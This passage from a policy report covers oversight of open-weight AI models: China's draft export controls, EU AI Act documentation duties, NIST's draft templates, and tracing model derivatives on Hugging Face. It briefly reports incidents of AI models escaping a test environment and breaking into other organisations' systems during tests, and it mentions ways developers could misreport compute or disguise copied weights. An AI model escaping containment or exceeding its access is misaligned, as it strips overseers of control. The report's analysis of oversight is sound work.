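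The ministry says that automatic licensing would let exports proceed almost as soon as a company reports them. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the *South China Morning Post* that it was unclear what this would mean in practice (cited in Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). Colville also warned that compliance work could delay or prevent Chinese developers from offering their best open-weight models through global cloud companies.

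Automatic licensing is a concession for restricted technologies, so it would not apply to anything on the prohibited list, which includes AI-driven tools for generating and mutating malicious code. Jincheng Tongda & Neal connect the cyber prohibitions to attacks on critical infrastructure, defence and core government systems, and say that AI which helps find software vulnerabilities would generally need a licence instead. It is not obvious how a general model that happens to be very good at hacking would be classified.

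### Registration before the rules are final

The announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register with the commerce ministry before they export any of the 40 technologies. They must report the sender, recipient, destination, purpose and expected value, according to etnet's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). The requirement covers selling a technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad and passing control of it to a foreign owner. Companies decide for themselves whether an export must be registered.

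An open-weight release fits this form badly because it has no single recipient, destination or price. ChinaTalk notes that the form also has a field for exports made without a contract, which may be meant for open releases. A social media account run by China's state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to etnet's *玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026). The broadcaster had an interest in calming the industry, and the report does not identify the technologies involved. But if the claim is accurate, publishing weights can trigger a report to the commerce ministry even though it triggers no filing with the CAC.

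ChinaTalk believes that the Chinese government is collecting this information to decide what to license. It found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with interim registration. The consultation closed on 15 November, and two days later Ding and Anderson still described the catalogue as a draft in Bloomberg. They also reported that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, had said in early November that it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers.

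### What developers did in autumn 2026

Several Chinese developers changed how they released models around this time. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Z.AI carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August.

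Ding and Anderson present these changes as following the government's proposal, but they quote no company giving it as the reason, and Z.AI took its precautions two months before the draft. Companies had other reasons for caution. Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at the British institute, and then in October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. In November Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological abilities, would become strong enough to do harm. American companies were also restricting their most capable cyber models.

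The draft may still have contributed, because companies knew about it well before October. According to etnet, officials began work on it in the first half of 2026 and consulted leading developers. Two lawyers at the Beijing firm Dacheng said the published version reflected several of the companies' concerns. A developer that expected a ban on malicious-code technology would have had good reason to weaken its next model's hacking skills.

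Commercial motives explain Alibaba's withholding of model weights at least as well as regulation does. It had already withheld the weights of a top model by April 2026, while DeepSeek and Moonshot continued to publish theirs. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, Webster's newsletter article on Reuters' July report of talks between the commerce ministry and AI companies, takes this as a sign of company strategy rather than government influence. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites an earlier ChinaTalk argument that laboratories could not keep paying for expensive training and giving the results away. The draft does not obviously favour closed models either, since it would license open releases automatically.

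The effect of the reductions is also uncertain. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing offensive cyber material from training is a good balance of cost and effect, but not perfect. The protection should last longer than training a model to refuse, because the model never learns some of the skills. A determined user with suitable data could still teach them to a downloaded copy.

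### Whether China is learning about models or controlling them

China divides this work among several bodies, none of which is a safety institute in the British sense. The CAC handles filings, the two ministries handle exports, and the planning agency is developing its own rules. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the standards body has begun drafting rules for how developers release and reuse open models.

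China's nearest counterpart to a national AI safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of research bodies including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It dates from February 2025 and mainly represents China in international discussions of AI safety. The 2023 filing measures predate it and give it no role. The commerce ministry says research institutes helped assess the export proposals but does not name them. Members of the association may have been among them.

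The filing system is arguably a source of knowledge, because officials receive far more than they publish. They know whom to contact about each service and which questions the provider tested it with. Because they can refuse a filing, providers have a strong reason to answer follow-up questions. Hadfield and colleagues wanted an American office to have much of this information and power. Export registration would add a record of which technology leaves China and who receives it, which the CAC's system lacks.

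There is a stronger case that the filings, at least, are mainly a form of content control. The duty to file depends on whether a service can influence the public, most of the tests concern the content of its output, and the system doesn't cover models that nobody offers to the mainland public, however dangerous they are. Webster describes Chinese rules for hosted AI services as unusually well developed, especially for political censorship and monitoring.

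Commentators disagree about what the export draft is for. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* that it signals a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open-weight models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing is making clear that it could cut off the supply of open models, but is not doing so now. China set a precedent for this in 2020, when it added algorithms to the same catalogue after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the app to an American company.

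In August, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) predicted a three-tier system in which developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. The draft matches this prediction for the top and bottom tiers, but for the middle tier it offers automatic licences, which leave little room for a security review.

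That also weakens an inference Webster draws from past releases. He argues that Beijing could have stopped DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials must not have thought the risk unacceptable. This is a reasonable account of what they believed, but it is not evidence that the models were safe, because the filing tests would not have shown officials how much a model could help an attacker.

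## Documentation rules: the EU's legal duties and the voluntary US draft standard

China's filing system covers a service and its answers. European Union law requires developers to keep a record of the model itself, and NIST is drafting a voluntary US standard for similar records. Both draw on two forms that AI researchers proposed in the late 2010s.

Timnit Gebru and colleagues first circulated *Datasheets for Datasets* in 2018. They took the idea from electronics, where components come with a sheet describing their properties. A datasheet records why a dataset was made, what it contains, how it was collected and cleaned, and which uses it is unsuitable for. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, including Gebru, proposed a similar document for trained models. A model card describes in a page or two what a model is for, how it performed in tests and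 where it fails. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report test results separately for different groups of people, because a good average can hide poor results for a minority.

Model cards are now widely used. Hugging Face displays a model's card at the top of its page if the uploader has written one, and the largest companies publish "system cards" of a hundred pages or more with their new models. But a model card can be three lines long, because developers have no common standard for what goes into one.

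### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets documentation duties for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and go into many products. The duties fall on the "provider", the company or person that develops a model and places it on the EU market, wherever they are based. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable* summarises a rough numerical test from guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025. A model should count as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. DeepSeek-V3 used about 33 times that amount. A model that produces only DNA or protein sequences would apparently fall outside the test however much compute it used, so these duties are of little help with biological models.

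The European Commission's *Article 53*, an official copy of the law as amended in July 2026, lists four duties for every provider:

- Keep technical documentation of the model, including how the provider trained and tested it and the results of its evaluation. The provider must hand this over if the AI Office or a national authority asks for it. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.
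- Give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do.
- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting the wishes of rights-holders who have opted out of data mining.
- Publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office.

Only the summary has to be public. *Annex XII*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the minimum information the law requires for companies building on the model, including its intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, licence and acceptable-use policy, and the type and origin of its training data.

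Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those with abilities advanced enough to cause large-scale harm. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries this risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Providers plan their computing budgets in advance, so they will often know months before release. The Commission can therefore learn about an open-weight model before its weights are public, but the provider doesn't have to wait for approval to publish them.

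A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk by other criteria, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and it can classify a model that the provider failed to report. A provider can ask for a reassessment of such a classification after six months, but needs new reasons.

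Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. This list would be the closest European equivalent to the American registry proposals, and more open than the McKernon design. No published list has been found so far, though one may exist.

Some open-weight models probably belong on the list. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs also passed the EU threshold, using twice that amount of compute. Without the list, outsiders have to estimate each model's training compute themselves and cannot tell whether the Commission agrees.

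### What goes into the Model Documentation Form

The Act alone does not make clear how much detail developers must provide, so independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which includes a form to fill in. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 organisations that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are not on the list, so several of the most important publishers of open weights have to satisfy the Commission in some other way.

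The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* separates what a developer gives to companies building on the model from what only the authorities can request. Its entries fall into seven groups.

| Group | What companies building on the model receive | What only the authorities can request |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The developer's legal name, the model's name and versions, release dates, and any earlier model it modifies | Evidence that a copy is authentic, such as a hash |
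| Design | The architecture in about 20 words, the types and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the number of parameters as a range | The main design choices with reasons, and the exact number of parameters |
| Distribution | Ways to obtain the model, the type of licence, and any code or data released with it | Every channel used in the EU, with the level of access each one gives, and the licence itself |
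| Use | The acceptable-use policy, intended or forbidden uses, suitable products, and the hardware and software needed | Nothing further |
| Training | Nothing | The main steps and the reasons for them |
| Data | The types of data, their broad sources and how the developer processed them | The amount, how the developer obtained and selected the data, their subject matter and languages, and any checks for illegal material or bias |
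| Compute and energy | Nothing | Training time, training compute, energy used, and the compute needed to run a standard task |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file. If anyone changes the file, the code changes too, so a tester can use the hash to confirm that a downloaded copy matches the file the developer documented.

The AI Office can ask for more exact numbers than national authorities can. For example, it gets training compute to two significant figures, while they get only the order of magnitude. The broad sources of data include web crawling, public datasets, private datasets obtained from others, users' own data and synthetic data (generated by a model or other software).

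The form is fairly short. The recommended lengths of the written answers add up to about 3,000 words, and a well-organised developer should already know most of the numbers it requires. Keeping the answers current is more work, because the developer has to revise them when the model changes.

Under the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), companies that build on a model receive the documentation meant for them without having to ask. They can also ask the developer further questions, which it should normally answer within 14 days. The developer publishes contact details for requests and keeps earlier versions of the documentation for ten years after placing the model on the market.

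The authorities, by contrast, receive nothing until the AI Office asks. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request and ask only for strictly necessary entries. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office. Developers therefore keep the completed forms in their own files, and an official who wanted to compare fifty models could not look them up in a database.

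Article 53 requires technical documentation to include the results of a model's evaluation, but the form has no entry for them. Developers of systemic-risk models have further documentation duties under the code's safety chapter, but the developer of a smaller model could complete the whole form without recording any results. This might not satisfy the law, because following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance. The AI Office can also ask for additional information, though officials would have to think to request the results.

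In a smaller mismatch, Annex XII entitles companies building on a model to its "number of parameters", but the form gives them only a range, such as 500 billion to one trillion. This hardly matters for an open-weight model, because those companies can count the parameters themselves.

### Open-source models and models made from other models

Article 53 exempts providers of some open-source models from the first two duties, writing technical documentation and preparing information for companies that build on the model. To qualify, the provider must publish the weights and information about the architecture and usage, under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. A licence like Meta's for Llama, which requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission, is hard to reconcile with that licence requirement.

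The provider of an exempt model must still have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content and cooperate with the authorities. If the model has systemic risk, the exemption does not apply and the provider must meet all the documentation duties.

The exemption makes sense for facts that people can read from the files, but not for the amount and content of the training data. A developer who claims the exemption also has no documentation duty to record the model's training compute, even though whether the model keeps its exemption depends mainly on whether that compute exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. If a developer wrongly believed, or pretended, that its model was at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, officials would have no record to check unless they asked for one.

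For derivative models, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines use another compute threshold. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For DeepSeek-V3, a third is about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By the usual formula, and with 37 billion active parameters, someone would have to train the model on nearly five trillion more tokens to reach it:

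1.1 × 10²⁴ ÷ (6 × 37 × 10⁹) ≈ 5 × 10¹² tokens

At $2 an hour for an H100 chip, the compute would cost about $1.5 million. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens, which is a lot for a hobbyist, takes about one five-thousandth of that compute. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, the guidelines substitute a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

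When a modifier becomes a provider, the code limits the documentation to the modification. The form has an entry for the earlier model's name and version, so readers could in principle trace a model's lineage. But almost every derivative will fall below the threshold, so its maker will have none of these duties. That is reasonable for the thousands of people who adapt a model to a new language or writing style. But it also exempts people who remove a model's safeguards, which takes very little compute, and people who merge two models, which takes almost none. A safety institute interested in such changes will have to find them by other means.

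### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for providers began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Under the special rules described in the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, so the later deadline applies to that model, but not to models DeepSeek placed on the EU market after August 2025.

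The AI Office can now request documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The fine for inadequate safety measures, for example, could reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. In extreme cases the Commission could restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled, though recalling published weights would be mostly symbolic.

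The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, less than a month after gaining the power to do so. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into two sets. One set covered safety and security, including independent evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release, and followed incidents that summer in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The other set went to companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. These companies had to supply the summaries and explain how they were complying with copyright law.

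Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies had not published summaries. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the Commission gave that figure for the requests on both subjects, so the number of missing summaries may be lower. Either way, a year after the duty began, some developers had not published the only document the law requires them to make public. Some of them may have had only older models on the market and been relying on the longer deadline.

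The Commission did not publish the recipients' names. According to cash.ch, the press had identified OpenAI and Anthropic by October. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported on 11 October that the recipients also included Chinese companies. The Commission was still reviewing the replies at that point. A request for information is a preliminary step and does not mean that a company has broken the law.

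Staff numbers may limit how closely officials read those replies. The Commission added 38 people to the AI Office before enforcement began, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, and they have to watch companies ranging from start-ups to OpenAI and DeepSeek. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three sources of outside help: a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and a separate channel for companies that build on a model and suspect its provider of breaking the rules. Such companies are well placed to notice bad documentation because they have to work with it.

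### NIST's voluntary draft

NIST announced its "zero drafts" project in March 2025. A zero draft is a nearly complete text that NIST gives to a standards committee as a starting point. One of the first two topics was documentation of datasets and models. In September 2025, NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) asked reviewers, among other things, which parts of the templates should be compulsory for anyone claiming to follow them. Reviewers had until 17 October to answer, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology opened consultation for proposed zero draft*.

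The first full draft followed in July 2026. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, provide one template for datasets, with seven headings, and another for models, with eight. The model headings are:

- identifying descriptors
- intended use
- usage rights and restrictions
- design
- training
- evaluation
- maintenance and monitoring
- governance

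The basic template requires only the identifying descriptors, so a document would conform if it contained just enough information to tell one model from another. Amironesei and Dunietz also offer a more detailed, optional "default profile". It adds a few requirements, such as a short description of the model and, where outsiders can use the model under set terms, the licence. It only recommends including information about training, test results and monitoring, so a developer could leave all of that out and still claim to conform.

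The draft is stricter about where information goes. If a developer includes something that matches one of the headings, it must appear under that heading, and nothing irrelevant may appear there. This would let someone search thousands of records for models with a certain licence or purpose, and Amironesei and Dunietz also recommend a machine-readable version for this reason. They leave each organisation to decide how much to disclose based on its objectives, and they describe the trade-offs, for example that test results can help an attacker as well as a customer. A company that wants to keep its training data secret can follow that advice and disclose very little.

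A safety institute could build on the draft by writing its own profile. Anyone may create a profile for a particular field, region or level of risk, and it can make optional headings compulsory but not the reverse. An institute's profile for open-weight models could require a hash, the names of parent models and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. Developers would be free to ignore the profile, but a government department that buys AI products could require it in its contracts, which would give some developers a reason to comply without any new law.

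Amironesei and Dunietz define a model as its architecture and parameters, excluding parts such as filters that check a chatbot's answers. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, had already criticised the 2025 outline for giving too little guidance on whole systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The criticism is fair for chatbots, since users interact with the model and its filters together. The narrow definition works well for open-weight models. Anyone who downloads the weights can run them without filters, so a reviewer needs documentation of the bare model.

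The standard, which would be voluntary, is far from finished. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026) lists 16 September 2026 as the comment deadline. After revising the text, NIST plans to submit it to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards. That committee would have to propose it to its international parent, which would have to accept it and could then change it. This process usually takes years. NIST does not plan to maintain the document afterwards and expects to be one contributor among many.

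### One model under both sets of rules

The EU form and the NIST profile treat the same facts about DeepSeek-V3 differently. The answers below are those DeepSeek could give, based on its technical report. If the model's licence counts as open-source, DeepSeek would not have to complete the EU form.

| Subject | EU Model Documentation Form | NIST default profile |
|---|---|---|
| Parent models | "N/A", because V3 is not a modified version of an earlier model | Optional; could mention that a model from DeepSeek's R1 series helped to teach V3 to reason |
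| Parameters | 6.7 × 10¹¹ for the AI Office; a range of 500 billion to one trillion for everyone else | Optional, as part of a short description |
| Amount of training data | 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens for the AI Office; 1 × 10¹³ for national authorities | Optional |
| Training compute | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the AI Office; 10²⁴ for national authorities | No entry under design or training |
| Test results | No entry | Recommended, with methods and known limits |
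| Licence | The licence itself for the authorities; its type for companies building on the model | Required |

The EU form covers what went into the model, and the answers are mostly confidential. NIST's template is better on what the model can do, and its answers are meant for the public, but developers decide whether to give them. An institute would want the EU form's figures on compute and data when choosing which models to test, but would get more from NIST's entries on test methods when checking a developer's claims.

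The row on parent models matters for tracking. DeepSeek used another model's answers to train V3, which developers call distillation, but did not build V3 by altering an earlier model's weights. The EU's entry on parentage covers only modification and fine-tuning, so DeepSeek could correctly enter "N/A" and leave companies building on V3 unaware of the link. The AI Office could still find the link in the description of any models used to generate synthetic data. NIST's entry on lineage explicitly covers distillation, but DeepSeek could leave it blank because the standard is voluntary.

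Neither form has a separate entry for active parameters, although the developer of a mixture-of-experts model could mention them when describing the design. Anyone who estimated V3's compute from its total parameters instead would wrongly place it above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

### How much developers disclose at present

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known measure of what large developers make public. Wan, Klyman and colleagues published the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, in December 2025. They scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, worth one point each, covering how a company builds its main model, what the model is like and how people use it. They asked the companies to submit reports and gathered public information on those that did not.

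The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the first edition's 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute and what happens after release.

The fall in the average score from 58 to 40 exaggerates the change because Wan, Klyman and colleagues introduced new indicators and scored several companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, for the first time. The wide range of scores is more informative. IBM's result suggests that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, although IBM depends less on having the most advanced model than OpenAI or Anthropic does. Publishing weights does not guarantee good documentation. DeepSeek and Alibaba had released the weights of some of the world's most popular models, and both scored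 far below IBM.

The index measures publication, so a company with a low score may still keep excellent records. The EU form could help with this, because it covers data and compute, two of the subjects on which companies publish least. But the answers would go to the AI Office, not the public, so they would not raise the companies' scores. Among the EU's documentation duties, only the summary of training content would add to what outsiders can read.

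### What an institute could check for itself

Critics of documentation rules worry that companies will fill in forms and nobody will find out whether the answers are true. The rules described here do little to prevent that. The AI Office sees a form only if it asks, no outside auditor has to sign it, and NIST's templates depend entirely on the developer's honesty. The Transparency Index has a similar weakness because it gives a point for disclosing a fact without testing whether the fact is correct.

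Unverified records can still be useful. A company that gives the AI Office false information risks a fine, and because records must be kept for ten years, investigators could compare an old answer with later evidence. It is also easier for a whistleblower to contradict a definite statement. Amironesei and Dunietz add that staff often behave differently when they expect outsiders to see their decisions, which is plausible but would be hard to measure.

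For an open-weight model, an institute can check much of the record itself. It can compute the hash, count the parameters and read the architecture from the files, and it can read the licence on the download page. It can also repeat the developer's tests if the developer has described them well enough. Small changes in the wording of questions or the time allowed for thinking can shift a score by several points, so an unexplained difference is not evidence of cheating. NIST's recommended entry on evaluation methods would help here, but the EU form has no equivalent.

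Training compute is harder, but an institute can at least find out whether a developer's figures agree with each other. DeepSeek says that the main training stage of V3 took 2.664 million hours of chip time. Dividing the compute by that time gives the speed at which each chip must have worked:

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2.664 × 10⁶ × 3,600) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second

This is about a third of the H800 chip's top speed at ordinary precision, and a smaller share of its top speed at the lower precision that DeepSeek used for much of the work. Both shares are believable. Spread over 2,048 chips, the same hours come to 54 days, which fits DeepSeek's statement that the stage took less than two months. A result of twice the chip's top speed would have meant that at least one of the figures was wrong.

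The AI Office could do this calculation for other models, because the form covers both compute and "hardware days". But developers need to give hardware days to only one significant figure. DeepSeek's 111,000 days would become 1 × 10⁵, which could mean anything between 95,000 and 150,000. The check would catch a developer who understated its compute by a factor of ten, but might miss one who understated it by 30% to stay below 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers also choose their own method for measuring compute, which the form requires them to describe until the Commission sets a common one, as Article 53 allows. The check would be much more useful if the Commission set one method and asked for two or three significant figures.

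Even then, a dishonest developer could invent a set of figures that agree. To rule this out, a reviewer has to check evidence from outside the form, such as cloud invoices, electricity bills or training logs. The AI Office can demand this evidence, but a safety institute without legal powers can only ask for it.

Claims about training data are the hardest to verify. A tester can give a model the opening of a particular document and see whether it continues word for word. If it does, that text was very probably in the training data, and a summary that excludes such material is wrong or incomplete. If it does not, the tester has learned little, because models do not retain most of the exact wording of their training data. An institute that suspected undeclared biological data could run the same kind of test with known gene sequences. Such tests could sometimes show that a developer had left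 something out, but almost never that a summary was complete.

Models that developers keep on their own servers are harder still to examine, because testers cannot open the files. The Commission does not want to rely only on what companies tell it. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by the German technology site Heise, it is building its own secure environments to test the most advanced models and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this.

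An institute outside the EU has no right to see the completed forms, and the AI Act's confidentiality rules limit what the AI Office can pass on. It could still ask developers for a copy. A company that has already filled in the form for the EU would have little extra work, and if it refused, the institute would at least know which figures it must estimate itself. For open-weight models, the institute could publish its own version of the record and mark each entry as measured, consistent with other figures, or stated only by the developer.

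## Finding models and their copies on public hosting sites

Before an institute can check a model's record, it has to know the model exists. For open-weight models, the obvious place to look is Hugging Face. On 28 October 2026, its *Models* page listed 3,192,960 of them. The analyst firm theCUBE Research reports that the total grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August, which comes to about 2,500 new models a day.

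Most of these uploads attract almost no users. According to theCUBE Research, 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of all models account for 99.2% of downloads. That 1.5% is about 44,000 models. An institute could not test that many either, but it could keep a useful record of each one.

### What an institute can read automatically

Hugging Face offers an API that lets a program request information about every public model. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used it to collect data on 1.86 million models, in batches of 1,000. The data took up about 500 megabytes, or 10 gigabytes with the full text of the model cards. An institute could therefore refresh its own copy every night on an ordinary laptop. The OECD already retrieves models and datasets through the same API, according to *Hugging Face*, a methodological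 note on its AI website.

| Entry | Use to an institute | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Upload date | Shows what is new | Accurate only since 2 March 2022; older models all carry that date |
| Downloads | Show roughly how popular a model is | Software can inflate them |
| Licence | Shows the stated terms of use | The uploader chooses it and may get it wrong |
| File hashes | Identify exact copies without downloading the weights | Any change to a file produces a new hash |
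| Declared parent | Links a derivative to its base model | The uploader can leave it out |

*Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) explains that each model sits in a version-controlled folder, so its owner can replace the files after release. An institute that tests a model should record the hashes along with the name, so that people can later tell which version it tested.

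Download counts need the most care. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that automated software accounts for huge numbers of downloads of old models. For example, a test routine used by the developers of vLLM, a program for running models, repeatedly downloads a small model that few people use. Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day, and for most comparisons ignored downloads of models more than a year old.

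By one count, 851,000 models had at least 200 downloads by August 2025. The percentages for 2026 imply only about 426,000. A model's lifetime downloads cannot fall, so unless owners deleted half of those models, the two figures must come from different ways of counting. An institute that sets a download threshold has to specify which count it means.

### Family trees

When uploaders name the parent of a derivative model, the links form a family tree. Laufer and colleagues describe one that starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 146 descendants. Eighteen come directly from IBM's model. Five of these are fine-tuned versions and the other 13 are compressed copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, have descendants of their own, but the tree still reaches five generations.

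Other families are far larger. Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's, in a report quoted by Constellation Research. In the first seven months of 2026, 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared each day. By the end of November there were more than 170,000 Qwen derivatives, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Alibaba claims more than 300,000, Fortune (2026) reports, but it may be including copies on other sites or using a looser definition.

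Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent models and their derivatives and found that the licences differed in 15% of them, or about 48,000. The changes were mostly from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, limits how people use the models and requires anyone who passes them on to include the same terms, but derivatives of Gemma-licensed models most often carried the Apache or MIT licences, which impose no such limits. Some of the people who uploaded these derivatives probably broke the original licence. An institute should therefore look up the base model's licence and not rely on the derivative's.

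Derivatives also tend to be less well documented than their parent models. On average, a parent's model card was about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". One-third of all the models had no card. A newly altered model, whose safeguards may have been weakened, is therefore likely to have the poorest record of what it does.

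Laufer and colleagues also compared the text of models' metadata, using methods from genetics. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. They read this as evidence that fine-tuning changes models in similar ways. Some of the resemblance may come from popular software that writes the same tags into everything it produces. Either way, similar metadata is poor evidence of which model came from which.

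### Who publishes the models people download

Longpre and colleagues had Hugging Face's internal download logs from June 2020 to August 2025, covering 2.2 billion downloads. Paid annotators added details on the 2,875 models that had been among the 200 most downloaded in any week. The team got the logs because several members work at Hugging Face, but they have published the dataset.

Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together received 40 to 60% of downloads. Their share then fell sharply as hobbyists and online groups began adapting image generators. In the year to August 2025, models less than a year old divided their downloads as follows:

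| Publisher | Share of downloads |
|---|---|
| Individuals with no stated affiliation | 33.8% |
| International and online groups | 23.8% |
| Chinese organisations | 17.1% |
| American organisations | 15.8% |

This was the first time China had overtaken the United States, and DeepSeek and Qwen accounted for most of its share. But more than half of the downloads were of models published by individuals and groups that no country's regulator could easily contact. The largest account was lmstudio-community, with 16.4%, which repackages other developers' models to run on personal computers. A warning sent only to the original developer would miss a large part of the audience. Sending it to the three most popular accounts as well would reach the publishers of nearly a third of these downloads.

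A publisher's nationality is also weak evidence of where a model came from. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* reports that most American open-weight models with over 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones.

Training data is becoming harder to trace. In 2022, 79% of downloads were of models whose developers had disclosed their training data and made it available. By 2025, that share had fallen to about 39%.

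### Recognising a copy that nobody has declared

The family trees depend on uploaders telling the truth. Many do, even about changes that would worry an institute. Hugging Face's list of trending models in October 2026 included a version of Qwen3.8-27B with "Uncensored" in its name and 1.73 million downloads, compared with 7.52 million for Alibaba's original. A simple text search would find this version. An institute has three kinds of test for copies whose makers hide the source model.

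**Exact hashes.** The institute compares the hash of each new file with those of known models. This takes almost no computation, because Hugging Face already publishes the hashes of large files, and false matches are unlikely enough to ignore. But changing one weight, or splitting the weights across more files, changes the hashes, so the copy no longer matches.

**Similarity of weights.** Developers usually start training from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights. Fine-tuning moves each weight only a little from where it was. If a and b are the corresponding weights of two models, a common measure of their similarity is

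similarity = Σ ab ÷ (√Σa² × √Σb²)

which gives 1 for identical weights and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The tester needs both sets of weights, in matching shapes.

In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues turned such comparisons into a statistical test of whether two models were trained from separate random starting weights. Across all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models, the test correctly identified every related pair. But the sample was small, and the developers were not trying to hide their models' origins.

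Someone who wants to hide a copy of a model can reorder the units within each layer. Their order is arbitrary, so moving them along with their connections scrambles the weights without changing any answer. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that matches units by how they respond to inputs. It still worked after reordering and even after individual layers were retrained, but it lacks the first test's exact guarantee about false alarms.

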